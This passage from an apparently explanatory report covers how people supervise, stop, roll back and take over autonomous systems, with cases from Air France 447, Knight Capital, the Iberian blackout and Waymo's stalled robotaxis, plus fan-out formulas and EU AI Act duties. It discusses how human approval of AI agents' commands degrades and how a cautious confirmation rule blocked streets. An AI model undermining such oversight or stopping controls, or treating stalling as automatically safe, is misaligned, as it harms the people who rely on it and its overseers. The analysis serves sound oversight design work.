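The formula requires a trustworthy value of p, and its result is very sensitive to that value. By the rule of three, showing that p is at least 0.99 takes about 300 similar units without an error, and the most unusual parts of a long task are the least likely to have such a record. Someone must also choose the target τ, and the formula doesn't account for the effort of a check or the harm from an error that lasts until the next check.

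A second quantity, q, is the chance that a check finds and corrects an error. Li and colleagues also assume that a check never spoils correct work. In their example of 100 units with a check after every 13, q is 0.99, and the chance that any check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%. But the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If q were that low, the upper limit on the chance of a remaining error would rise to about 99%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. Reviewing a finished stretch of work may well be easier than judging a prompt in the middle of it, but someone needs to measure the difference.

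The model doesn't show whether frequent checks are better than rare ones. With p and q at their original values, a single check at the end has a failure limit of about 1%, compared with 3.8% for eight checks. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only the final result, while the second counts a failure at any check, even if a later check repairs it. Both are also upper limits, so either true failure rate could be the higher one. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether intermediate checks are worthwhile.

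The formula is most useful for showing how quickly small error rates add up, and perhaps for choosing a first schedule to test. Even a well-chosen interval can put a check one step after an irreversible action. Li and colleagues therefore also call for a check before any such action, regardless of the schedule, and for automatic safeguards where the consequences would come too fast for a person to step in.

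## How people take over, stop or repair a running system

A supervisor who notices a problem has to choose a response. A complete stop is the best-known option, but a milder response is often enough, and stopping sometimes does more damage than the fault.

### From advice to shutdown

The table lists seven interventions from mildest to strongest, using the online shop's refund agent as the example.

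| Intervention | What people do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Tell the agent that a batch of kettles is faulty | The agent ignores or misreads the advice |
| Narrow the bounds | Cut the limit from $50 to $10 a refund | Fraudsters switch to many small claims |
| Pause | Hold new refunds for an hour | Honest customers wait, and a backlog builds up |
| Undo | Cancel payments that the bank has not yet sent | Some of those customers were owed the money |
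| Repair | Correct the rule that lets faked photos through | The new rule has a fault of its own |
| Take over | Decide each claim by hand | Staff are slow or out of practice |
| Shut down | Switch off the agent and its payment connection | Other services that use the connection stop too |

The steps are ordered roughly by how much of the work people take away from the system, not by risk. A pause is often safer than an attempt to undo or repair something, because it needs no diagnosis. For example, a supervisor can hold payments before knowing whether fraud or a faulty product explains a rise in claims. If the system can pause safely, it is therefore usually best to contain the harm before looking for the cause.

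People can also choose how much of the system to act on. If one of eight servers misbehaves, they can take it out of service entirely and leave the other seven running.

### What an interface has to offer

Designers often provide only an emergency stop. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people also need ways to change a system's behaviour temporarily, after which it resumes normal operation. He uses "intervention" only for these temporary changes, not for shutdowns or permanent repairs.

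Herrmann's clearest example is the emergency brake assistant in lorries. When a car joins the motorway close in front, the assistant may brake even though the driver sees no danger. Some drivers switch it off at junctions like this and then forget to switch it on again. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a set time. The assistant then comes back on and signals that it is active again.

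He sets out several requirements for an interface of this kind:

- People can see, without relying on memory, what they need to decide whether and how to step in.
- The interface makes clear when an intervention begins and ends, and who controls what in the meantime. Everyone affected can see this, not just the person who stepped in.
- The controls are as quick to reach and as simple as an emergency stop.
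- People can end the intervention quickly and undo its effects where necessary.
- The system records what they did, and they can add their reasons.
- They can act separately on what the system senses, what it decides and what it does.

A record of interventions matters because frequent interventions of one kind are a sign that the system needs a permanent change. If lorry drivers suspend the assistant at every motorway entrance, engineers should adjust it for entrances.

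Herrmann derives these requirements from design principles and worked examples, and acknowledges that no empirical study has yet derived them. He knows of no complete interface of this kind, only single features such as the party mode on a heating system. The list is still useful because several of the accidents below involved an interface or procedure that failed to meet one of the requirements.

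His ranking of interventions is less convincing. He orders six levels by mental effort, from a simple pause to changes that affect several connected processes. He puts taking direct control on only the second level because a practised person can rely on routine. That may be true of a driver steering past roadworks on a clear day, but taking over can be very hard when the system hands over control because something has failed.

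### The five steps of a takeover

Suppose a car driving itself along a motorway alerts the driver to roadworks that it can't handle. The driver has to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide whether to brake or change lanes, act, and then steady the car in its lane at a safe speed.

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from less than a second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at another task, and faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment or if the alert included a sound or vibration.

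Drivers also took over faster in urgent situations, so the average takeover time partly reflects how little time the experiments allowed. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let drivers take over at their own pace, and some took 2 seconds while others took more than 25.

People who take over a system quickly may still control it badly. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with 5 seconds reacted sooner, but their manoeuvres were generally worse. Kathrin Zeeb and colleagues found in 2016 that distracted drivers got their hands back on the wheel about as quickly as the others but then steered less accurately. Moving the hands is close to a reflex, but understanding the traffic takes longer, and reaction time doesn't measure it.

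Stabilising the vehicle is the slowest part of taking over. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers in their simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. A limit that allows time only for the driver's first action is therefore set too late.

United Nations Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. It calls the alert that tells the driver to take over a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally a controlled stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand starts, though a severe fault can justify starting sooner. The regulation at first limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130.

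Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time but well below the time that Merat's drivers needed to settle. When a handover is predictable, the regulation requires the car to demand it early enough to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 160 or so to stop if it brakes fairly gently, slowing by 4 metres per second each second. The demand must then come more than 500 metres before the place where the car can no longer drive itself.

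The automatic stop protects against a driver who does nothing, but less well against one who grabs the wheel after two seconds and steers into the next lane, because taking over cancels the stop.

When a person takes over from a software agent, understanding what the agent has done usually takes the longest. A developer who picks up a half-finished task may have hundreds of changes to read before making their own, but nothing requires them to finish reading first.

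### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the official findings quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

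The final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructs the next four minutes from the flight recorders. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was close to the maximum height and speed at which it could fly. It was starting to roll to the right, and its engines were giving less thrust than level flight required. The automatic thrust control also disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

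The pilot flying began the takeover at once, saying "I have the controls." He then moved the stick from side to side, nearly as far as it would go, and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. Within 11 seconds both pilots knew that they had lost reliable speed readings, but they never agreed on a plan. The other co-pilot told him several times to descend, and he partly complied.

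The pilots had a lot of information, but much of it was misleading. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot how to steer, disappeared when the speed data failed. The bars came back by themselves seconds before the main stall warning began, and they indicated a climb. The BEA thinks the pilot probably followed them. The procedure for unreliable speed recommends switching the flight director off for this reason, but the crew had left it on.

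The second co-pilot tried to help by switching the source of the data on his colleague's display. The original source was about to recover, so the switch prolonged the false speed reading there.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. They may not have recognised it amid the other noise, or may have distrusted it after two brief earlier warnings. The pilot flying also seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, which calls for nearly the opposite response to a stall. He selected full thrust but kept raising the nose.

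When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. Its angle to the airflow was by then so extreme that the system rejected its own speed readings, and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had made a mistake. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

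The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the previous training season, so a general lack of practice, discussed earlier as skill loss, does not fully explain what happened. They had to recognise the fault, sort out contradictory signals and fly by hand at high altitude, all at the same time.

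It was also unclear which pilot had control of the aircraft. At one point the second co-pilot took priority for his own stick, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so. Herrmann's requirement that everyone can see who is in control would apply here, as would his call for a clear return to automatic operation. The autopilot would have stayed off until a pilot pressed a button, but the flight director resumed giving guidance without a button press.

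### When stopping does harm

An aircraft can't stop in flight. Stopping software can also leave problems behind, even though anyone with access can end a program.

Suppose the refund agent handles each claim by paying the customer, marking the order as refunded, and then sending an email. If a supervisor ends the program right after the payment, the order won't be marked as refunded, and the agent may pay again when it restarts. Programmers can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment service ignore any request with a number it has already processed.

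Ending an agent's program doesn't cancel payments already in the bank's queue, and other agents or scheduled jobs it started may keep running. A stop command should therefore also cover work the agent has passed on, and the supervisor needs a list of that work.

Other systems may depend on the one that stops, as many depended on the database in the AWS outage. A driverless car that reaches a minimal risk condition in a traffic lane may be safe itself but still block an ambulance.

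One compromise is to stop giving the system new work and let it finish what it has begun. This works well before maintenance but badly when an agent is deleting files, because it lets the agent finish deleting them.

When either choice does harm, people can compare the two. Let r be the harm per minute while the system runs, t the minutes needed to repair it without stopping, and S the harm from stopping it now. Stopping is better if:

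r × t > S

If wrong refunds cost $200 a minute and a repair takes 30 minutes, letting the agent run during the repair costs $6,000. If stopping the agent costs $2,000 in delays and complaints, the supervisor should stop it. The repair time is usually the least certain number, because nobody knows how long it will take to find an unknown fault. A team can agree in advance to stop the system after a set time, such as 10 minutes, even if they seem close to finding the fault.

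### Checkpoints, rollback and compensation

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. Rolling back means restoring that copy, which removes both the damage and the good work done since it was saved.

Frequent checkpoints reduce the loss but take time themselves. In 1974 the computer scientist John Young derived a simple approximation for the best interval between them:

interval = √(2 × time to save a checkpoint × average time between failures)

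If saving takes 1 minute and the system fails every 450 minutes on average, the best interval between saves is √900, or 30 minutes. The formula assumes that people notice each failure at once. If a fault corrupts data for a week before anyone notices, the recent checkpoints all contain the corruption, so operators also need to keep older ones.

Rollback works only on what the system's owner controls. For anything else, people need a compensating action, a new step that makes up for an earlier one. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described how to organise long tasks this way, and called such tasks sagas. Programmers divide the task into steps and write a compensating action for each. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

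| Action | Way back | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Restore the saved version | The loss of later edits |
| Pay a customer | Ask for the money back | A refusal or a bank fee |
| Buy shares | Sell them | A loss if the price has moved |
| Send an email | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first one |
| Publish a password | Change it | Someone may already have used it |
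| Delete the only copy of a file | None | The whole loss |

A tested method for restoring a system to an earlier state is much more useful than one that has only been planned. Actions meant to reverse the effects of a mistake can also fail, for example when an agent books the wrong hotel and the hotel no longer accepts cancellations.

### Knight Capital's repair

Rolling back software can also make a fault worse. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent customers' share orders to the market, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order by the SEC, the US markets regulator.

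Knight was adding a new feature to the program, which ran on eight servers. Orders for this feature carried a marker that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A later change had left Power Peg unable to detect when it had bought or sold enough. A technician missed one server when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

When trading opened, the seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market. Staff saw a large position building, but the account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and nothing stopped trading automatically when the firm exceeded it.

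Knight's technology team tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The marked orders kept arriving and now activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

Restoring the previous version is usually a sensible response when trouble follows an update. It failed here because the update involved both the code on the servers and the marker on the orders, and the team reversed only the code. The old code had been harmless only as long as no order carried the marker. Before a rollback, people should therefore check that everything the old version depended on has not changed.

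In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Stopping the program ended the trades but did not undo them. Knight still owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares and owed others it had sold, and it lost over $460 million on these positions.

Stopping the program would have had drawbacks, since it handled 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares, but with losses on that scale it was still clearly the better choice. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the program when it behaved abnormally, and that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without it, engineers had to decide under pressure whether to cut off their employer's customers. Herrmann argues that in less dramatic cases too, many employees will dare to overrule an AI only if their organisation backs them.

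### The Iberian blackout

Knight's staff had misunderstood the fault. Grid operators in Spain applied a known remedy that worked but left the grid more exposed to a different problem.

On 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal began to oscillate at 12:03 pm. The first episode lasted about five minutes, and a second began at 12:19 and lasted about three. In the second, generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe, like weights joined by springs. Such swings are common, but operators have to damp them before they grow.

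Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* why the remedy raised the voltage. Power lines tend to lower the voltage when they carry a heavy current and raise it when they are lightly loaded. The operators reconnected 10 lines, which spread the current more thinly, and reduced exports to France, which cut the flow across Spain. They also disconnected some reactors, which are large coils that lower the voltage. All three measures raised the voltage. A fourth measure, fixing the flow on a direct-current link to France, had no direct effect on it.

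From 12:32 the voltage climbed quickly. Large wind and solar plants reduced their output, and under Spanish rules they did less to hold the voltage down as their output fell. Protective equipment then began to disconnect plants because the voltage at their connections was too high. Those plants had been helping to lower the voltage, so each disconnection raised it further and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:24 all of mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power.

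About 58% of shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the official findings by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that operators had disconnected some of it only minutes earlier, because the oscillations had made the voltage dip.

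Sources disagree about how much the damping contributed to the blackout. Bialek writes that it raised the voltage significantly and led plants to disconnect. The ENTSO-E panel says that the measures succeeded, that the resulting voltage rise stayed within the operating range, and that no single cause explains the blackout. The panel's account seems more careful, because the oscillations had ended about ten minutes before the final rise began and the voltage had settled in between. The damping probably reduced the safety margin without starting the collapse. It is also not clear that doing nothing would have been safer, since large oscillations can break up a grid too.

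EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, makes a different criticism. Because the oscillations kept coming back that morning, it concludes that the operators treated the symptoms and not the cause. The panel traced the first episode to the electronic controls of generating equipment in southern Spain. Bialek warns that the usual remedies may not work on that kind of oscillation.

Automatic defences also made the voltage problem worse. When the loss of generation lowered the grid's frequency, they disconnected customers to restore the balance. This is the right response to a shortage of power, but it further reduced the load on the lines. Investigators found that blocking this defence would not have prevented the blackout. The link to France kept exporting power that Spain now needed, because operators had fixed its flow during the earlier oscillations.

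An intervention that uses up a safety margin should come with a second step that restores it. In this case, operators could have reconnected shunt reactors as soon as the swings died down, or had equipment do it automatically. About half of the shunt reactors in France can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly, and the panel recommends automatic control for Spain too. After the first large loss of generation, the grid collapsed in 27 seconds, which was too little time for people to make the decision.

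### Late corrections cause swings

People can also make a steady system oscillate by acting on old information. Suppose a cloud service needs 200 servers and has 160. Every five minutes, a supervisor checks a server count that is five minutes old and adds or removes the difference between that reading and 200. Each change takes effect by the next check.

| Minutes | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
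|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, correcting the full error | 160 | 160 | 200 | 240 | 240 | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Servers, correcting half of it | 160 | 160 | 180 | 200 | 210 | 210 | 205 | 200 |
| Servers, correcting a quarter of it | 160 | 160 | 170 | 180 | 188 | 193 | 196 | 198 |

At minute 10 the service has the right number, but the reading still shows a shortage of 40, so the supervisor adds 40 more. Full corrections make the number swing between 160 and 240 forever, although each decision looks reasonable. If e is the shortage at each check and g is the share of it that the supervisor corrects, then:

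next e = current e − g × previous e

The swings die out only if g is below 1, and the number never overshoots if g is a quarter or less. Longer delays require smaller corrections. With readings ten minutes old, the swings die out only if g is below about 0.62, and full corrections (g = 1) make them grow.

The supervisor could make smaller changes or wait to see the effect of each one. Keeping count of corrections already under way would be better still. If the screen showed "160 running, 40 starting", the supervisor would know not to order another 40.

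People are more likely to make the same mistake in an emergency, when they want to act strongly and see a result at once. The pilot of Flight 447 may have been overcorrecting when he moved his stick from side to side and the aircraft kept rolling. If so, the delay was in his own reactions rather than in an instrument.

### Returning to automatic operation

Herrmann wants a system to resume automatically after a set time or event, so that nobody forgets to switch it back on. This works when the reason for stepping in passes by itself, as when a parking car waits for a group of children to go by. It is dangerous after a fault, because a timer that restarts the refund agent after an hour will also restart the wrong payments unless somebody has repaired the agent. In that case, a person should have to approve the restart.

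Returning a system to service can cause a second failure. Spain's grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds and took until about four the next morning to restore. Operators restarted it in separate areas and then joined them together, with help from France and Morocco. Power Magazine reports that restarts failed in several areas, including Galicia and Andalusia, and that neighbouring areas had to supply them with power instead. Solar plants that operators could not control made it hard to keep the small restarted areas stable. Telephone systems at some power companies had also failed. The panel recommends realistic restart tests at least every three years, clear rules for reconnecting solar power, and communications that keep working for at least 24 hours without public networks.

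A supervisor can bring an AI agent back in stages as well. For the refund agent, they might be:

1. The agent recommends a decision on each claim, and staff make the payment.
2. The agent pays claims of up to $10 by itself, with a low daily cap.
3. The agent gets its $50 limit back, and staff check a sample of its payments.

Before each step, people need evidence that the fault has gone. If the agent used to get 1 claim in 20 wrong, ten correct decisions in a row are weak evidence, because the faulty agent would get ten right about 60% of the time. By the rule of three, it takes about 60 correct decisions in a row, all on the kind of claim that caused the trouble, to be 95% confident that the error rate is now below 1 in 20.

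Staff need a separate plan for the backlog, because releasing a day's worth of held claims at once could set off the $2,000 alarm that stopped the agent in the first place, even if every claim is honest. They can release the claims slowly, oldest first, and leave the alarm threshold unchanged. Raising the threshold would be easier, but somebody would have to remember to lower it again.

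## How many systems one person can supervise

Taking over one system can be hard, and many supervisors look after several. The number one person can manage depends on how long each system runs well without attention and how much attention it then needs.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working acceptably again. The formula is:

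systems per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6 robots. While the person spends 4 minutes on each of the other five, the first works alone for 20 minutes.

A higher fan-out, meaning more robots per supervisor, isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot can go longer without help because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it may get less done. A robot that accepted instructions written in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take more time than it saved.

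### Why the real number is lower

The formula assumes the robots need help one after another. A person with six robots has no spare time, so when two need help at once, one has to wait.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two probably take longer with each added robot. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's simulated search tasks, adding robots beyond about eight brought diminishing returns. Olsen and Wood also found that people often redirected a robot before it got stuck, partly because they didn't trust it to sort out small problems, so tests of how long a robot could run unaided overestimated how long people would leave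 it alone.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured how long drones waited for their human supervisor. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. On average, a drone waited 82 seconds while the person worked out what to do with it, 35 seconds while the person was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the person had not noticed that it needed help. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

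Cummings and Mitchell add the last two kinds of waiting to the formula:

systems per person = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the earlier example, 4 minutes of waiting would reduce the number of robots from 6 to 3.5, so the person could supervise only three. In the harder drone sessions, the correction lowered the predicted number by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest reduction, 36%, was for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired automatically unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In another version, the software recommended ways to avoid future busy periods, and people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed drones that needed immediate help.

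Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But the main finding is plausible, since people are generally bad at noticing rare problems while they do something else. Cummings and Mitchell treat even the corrected number as an upper limit. They cite studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If each robot needs 4 minutes in every 24, six robots would keep a person busy all the time, and four would keep them busy 67% of the time.

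### Supervision as a queue

A company with a large fleet can have its staff answer requests from any vehicle, instead of giving each person a few vehicles to watch. The average number of people busy is then:

people busy = vehicles × time per request ÷ time between one vehicle's requests

In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, each car sends one request every four hours (14,400 seconds), and each request takes a person 30 seconds to handle. The requests would keep about 6 people busy on average (3,000 × 30 ÷ 14,400).

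The company needs more than six people on duty because requests sometimes arrive close together, but a few spare people are enough on an ordinary day. If requests arrive independently and vary randomly in length, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of 28 seconds with seven people, 7 seconds with eight and 1 second with ten.

Now suppose something makes every car send a request every five minutes. By the same formula, the service needs 300 people. If only 70 are on duty, they can answer 140 requests a minute, while 3,000 moving cars would send 600. Cars that stop to wait send no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, with only about 700 cars moving at any moment. Each car then drives for five minutes and waits about 16 minutes for an answer.

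The cars drive as well as before, but fan-out, the number of cars one person can supervise, has fallen from 481 to 11. Fan-out depends on conditions as well as on the machine, and bad conditions can affect all the cars in a city at once.

Averages can hide this risk in small groups too. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests of single robots that one operator looking after ten would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. The paper warns that these averages do not limit the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times.

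### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights faster than remote staff could answer them, and cars stood still while they waited.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled for two minutes or more, while The Voice of San Francisco reported almost 1,600 stoppages. The figures probably count stoppages rather than separate cars, because Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds, and one car could stop several times.

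The backlog spread to Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. The city's 911 dispatchers called the line 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

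Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. The company says it paused as the outage continued and officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie, quoted by Axios, said he had heard that the cars were blocking emergency vehicles, called Waymo's chief executive and asked for their immediate removal. Both accounts can be true, but if the mayor's call prompted the suspension, the fleet's last safeguard depended on an outsider noticing the problem and knowing whom to call.

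### How a cautious rule became a hazard

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. They made sense with a small fleet. If each car in a blackout sends a 30-second request every five minutes, 50 cars keep five people busy and 1,000 cars need 100 people.

Each request may still have been reasonable for the car that sent it. But under the rule, waiting counted as the safe choice, and a car waiting at a junction can block other traffic, including other robotaxis. According to Waymo, the rule had worked in smaller outages. Those outages had never filled the queue, so they were weak evidence of how the rule would work in a large one.

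Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

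*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a legal commentary by Bryant Walker Smith published by a Stanford research centre, offers three explanations for the jams, which he labels as speculation. The cars may have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have sorted and assigned the requests badly. Poor sorting can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone, for example if staff answer a car before the one blocking it.

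Waymo described a backlog, which fits a shortage of staff or poor sorting better than the first two explanations. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the company said it had since created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. This suggests its earlier sorting could have been better, but doesn't show how much of the delay was due to poor sorting.

Waymo's representatives apologised at the hearing and said that the company could add remote staff when demand rose, and that it had updated its cars and emergency procedures. They declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, what the ratio of remote staff to cars was, or when staffing would increase. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, later told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. She was right to distinguish the two, because enough staff for an average day can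 be far too few when every car needs help.

### How many people are on duty

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, but the assistants work as a shared pool, answering requests rather than watching particular cars. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that the cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers. Assistants take only the kinds of request they are certified for, and a team in the United States handles the most complex cases, such as collisions, so fewer than 70 people are available for a difficult problem.

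If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 people can answer at most one per car every 21 minutes. Cars may need help much less often, but outsiders cannot check. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without knowing that rate and how long each request takes, outsiders can learn little from the number of staff about whether they could cope with an emergency.

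The time also depends on what remote staff may do. Most of the companies only let them advise the car. Tesla also lets them drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. This could clear a blocked junction without a tow truck, but a person steering one car can't help any others.

### Several software agents at once

A developer who runs several coding agents faces the same limits, but there are few good measurements of how many agents one person can supervise. Recent figures come mainly from robots and drones, and may not apply well to coding agents. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and the main interventions took between 5 and 51 seconds. A developer may need much longer than that to understand what an agent has changed.

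If an agent works for 20 minutes and the developer spends 4 minutes checking the result, the formula gives 20 ÷ 4 + 1, or six agents. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, it gives 20 ÷ 15 + 1, or about two. The developer can still run six by skimming, and may feel just as productive, but approving work without catching its faults doesn't bring it up to an acceptable standard. The number of agents running at once is therefore a poor measure of how many someone is really supervising.

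Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing 50 or more approval prompts in a session. If fatigue was part of the reason, running five agents could worsen the problem, because the developer would reach 50 prompts about five times as fast.

Software agents can also need help at the same time. If several use the same database and it fails, they may all stop or try workarounds. Programs written by AI agents also tend to fail on the same inputs, so one misleading instruction could cause several agents to fail. A fleet operator can divide the extra work among its staff, but a developer working alone has to handle all of it.

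### Five ways to avoid the backlog

The table shows the effect of five remedies on the made-up fleet in its bad state, when 3,000 cars each send a 30-second request every five minutes and 70 people are on duty.

| Remedy | Example | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Each car asks every 30 minutes | 50 people busy instead of 300 | Cars make more decisions that nobody checks |
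| Shared answers | One answer serves 20 cars | 15 people busy | A wrong answer misleads 20 cars |
| Reserve staff | 230 more people start work | Enough people on average, with none to spare | They cost a lot and may arrive too late |
| Smaller fleet | At most 700 cars are on the road | 70 people busy | Fewer rides on ordinary days |
| Safe state without a person | Unanswered cars park themselves | Cars can wait safely | The service stops, and parking may run out |

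Reducing requests for help is useful every day as well as in an emergency. Motional, another driverless car company, told Markey that unusual fixed obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% in 2026, after its cars got better at avoiding them. These figures are shares, so they don't show how far the total fell. The outage information that Waymo now gives its cars should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood could create problems that nobody has prepared the cars for.

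When a surge of requests has a single cause, staff can give many vehicles the same answer. An operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they work independently, but *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that sending one command to many robots greatly reduces the time spent on each. In a blackout, staff could confirm once that the lights in a district are out, but a shared answer could not confirm that each car's junction is clear. It could also repeat a mistake across a fleet. Markey's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

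Reserve staff are most useful for moderate surges. Keeping 300 people ready for work that normally occupies six would be very expensive, and a backlog can form before any of them start work. Some spare capacity is still worthwhile outside emergencies. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in a simulation that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

A limit on fleet size works best if it depends on how many people are available to help. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, transfers requests to another centre, adds staff or reduces the number of robotaxis in service. By contrast, a rideshare driver quoted in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) wants California to cap self-driving cars at 5% of the state's rideshare vehicles.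 That would limit how many cars could get stuck, but a small fleet with too few staff could still block a street.

The most dependable remedy is a safe state that does not need a person, because it works even if the company has badly underestimated the surge. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. This is harder on city streets, where hundreds of cars may be looking for parking at once and a car can legally reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in a traffic lane. An operator should therefore start withdrawing its fleet while the roads are still clear. It could set its system to stop accepting new trips when the average wait for an answer exceeds one minute, so that the decision does not depend on an overloaded control room or a call from the mayor.

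## Who is required to intervene and who is held responsible

Several laws and official policies require that people be able to supervise autonomous systems. Some regulate the system's bounds, others regulate how it can be stopped, and others regulate the person who supervises it. After an accident, prosecutors and regulators must decide whether to blame that person, the company or both.

### What four sets of rules require

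The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for overseeing systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to notice malfunctions, interpret and override the output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and stop the system in a safe state.

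Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it.

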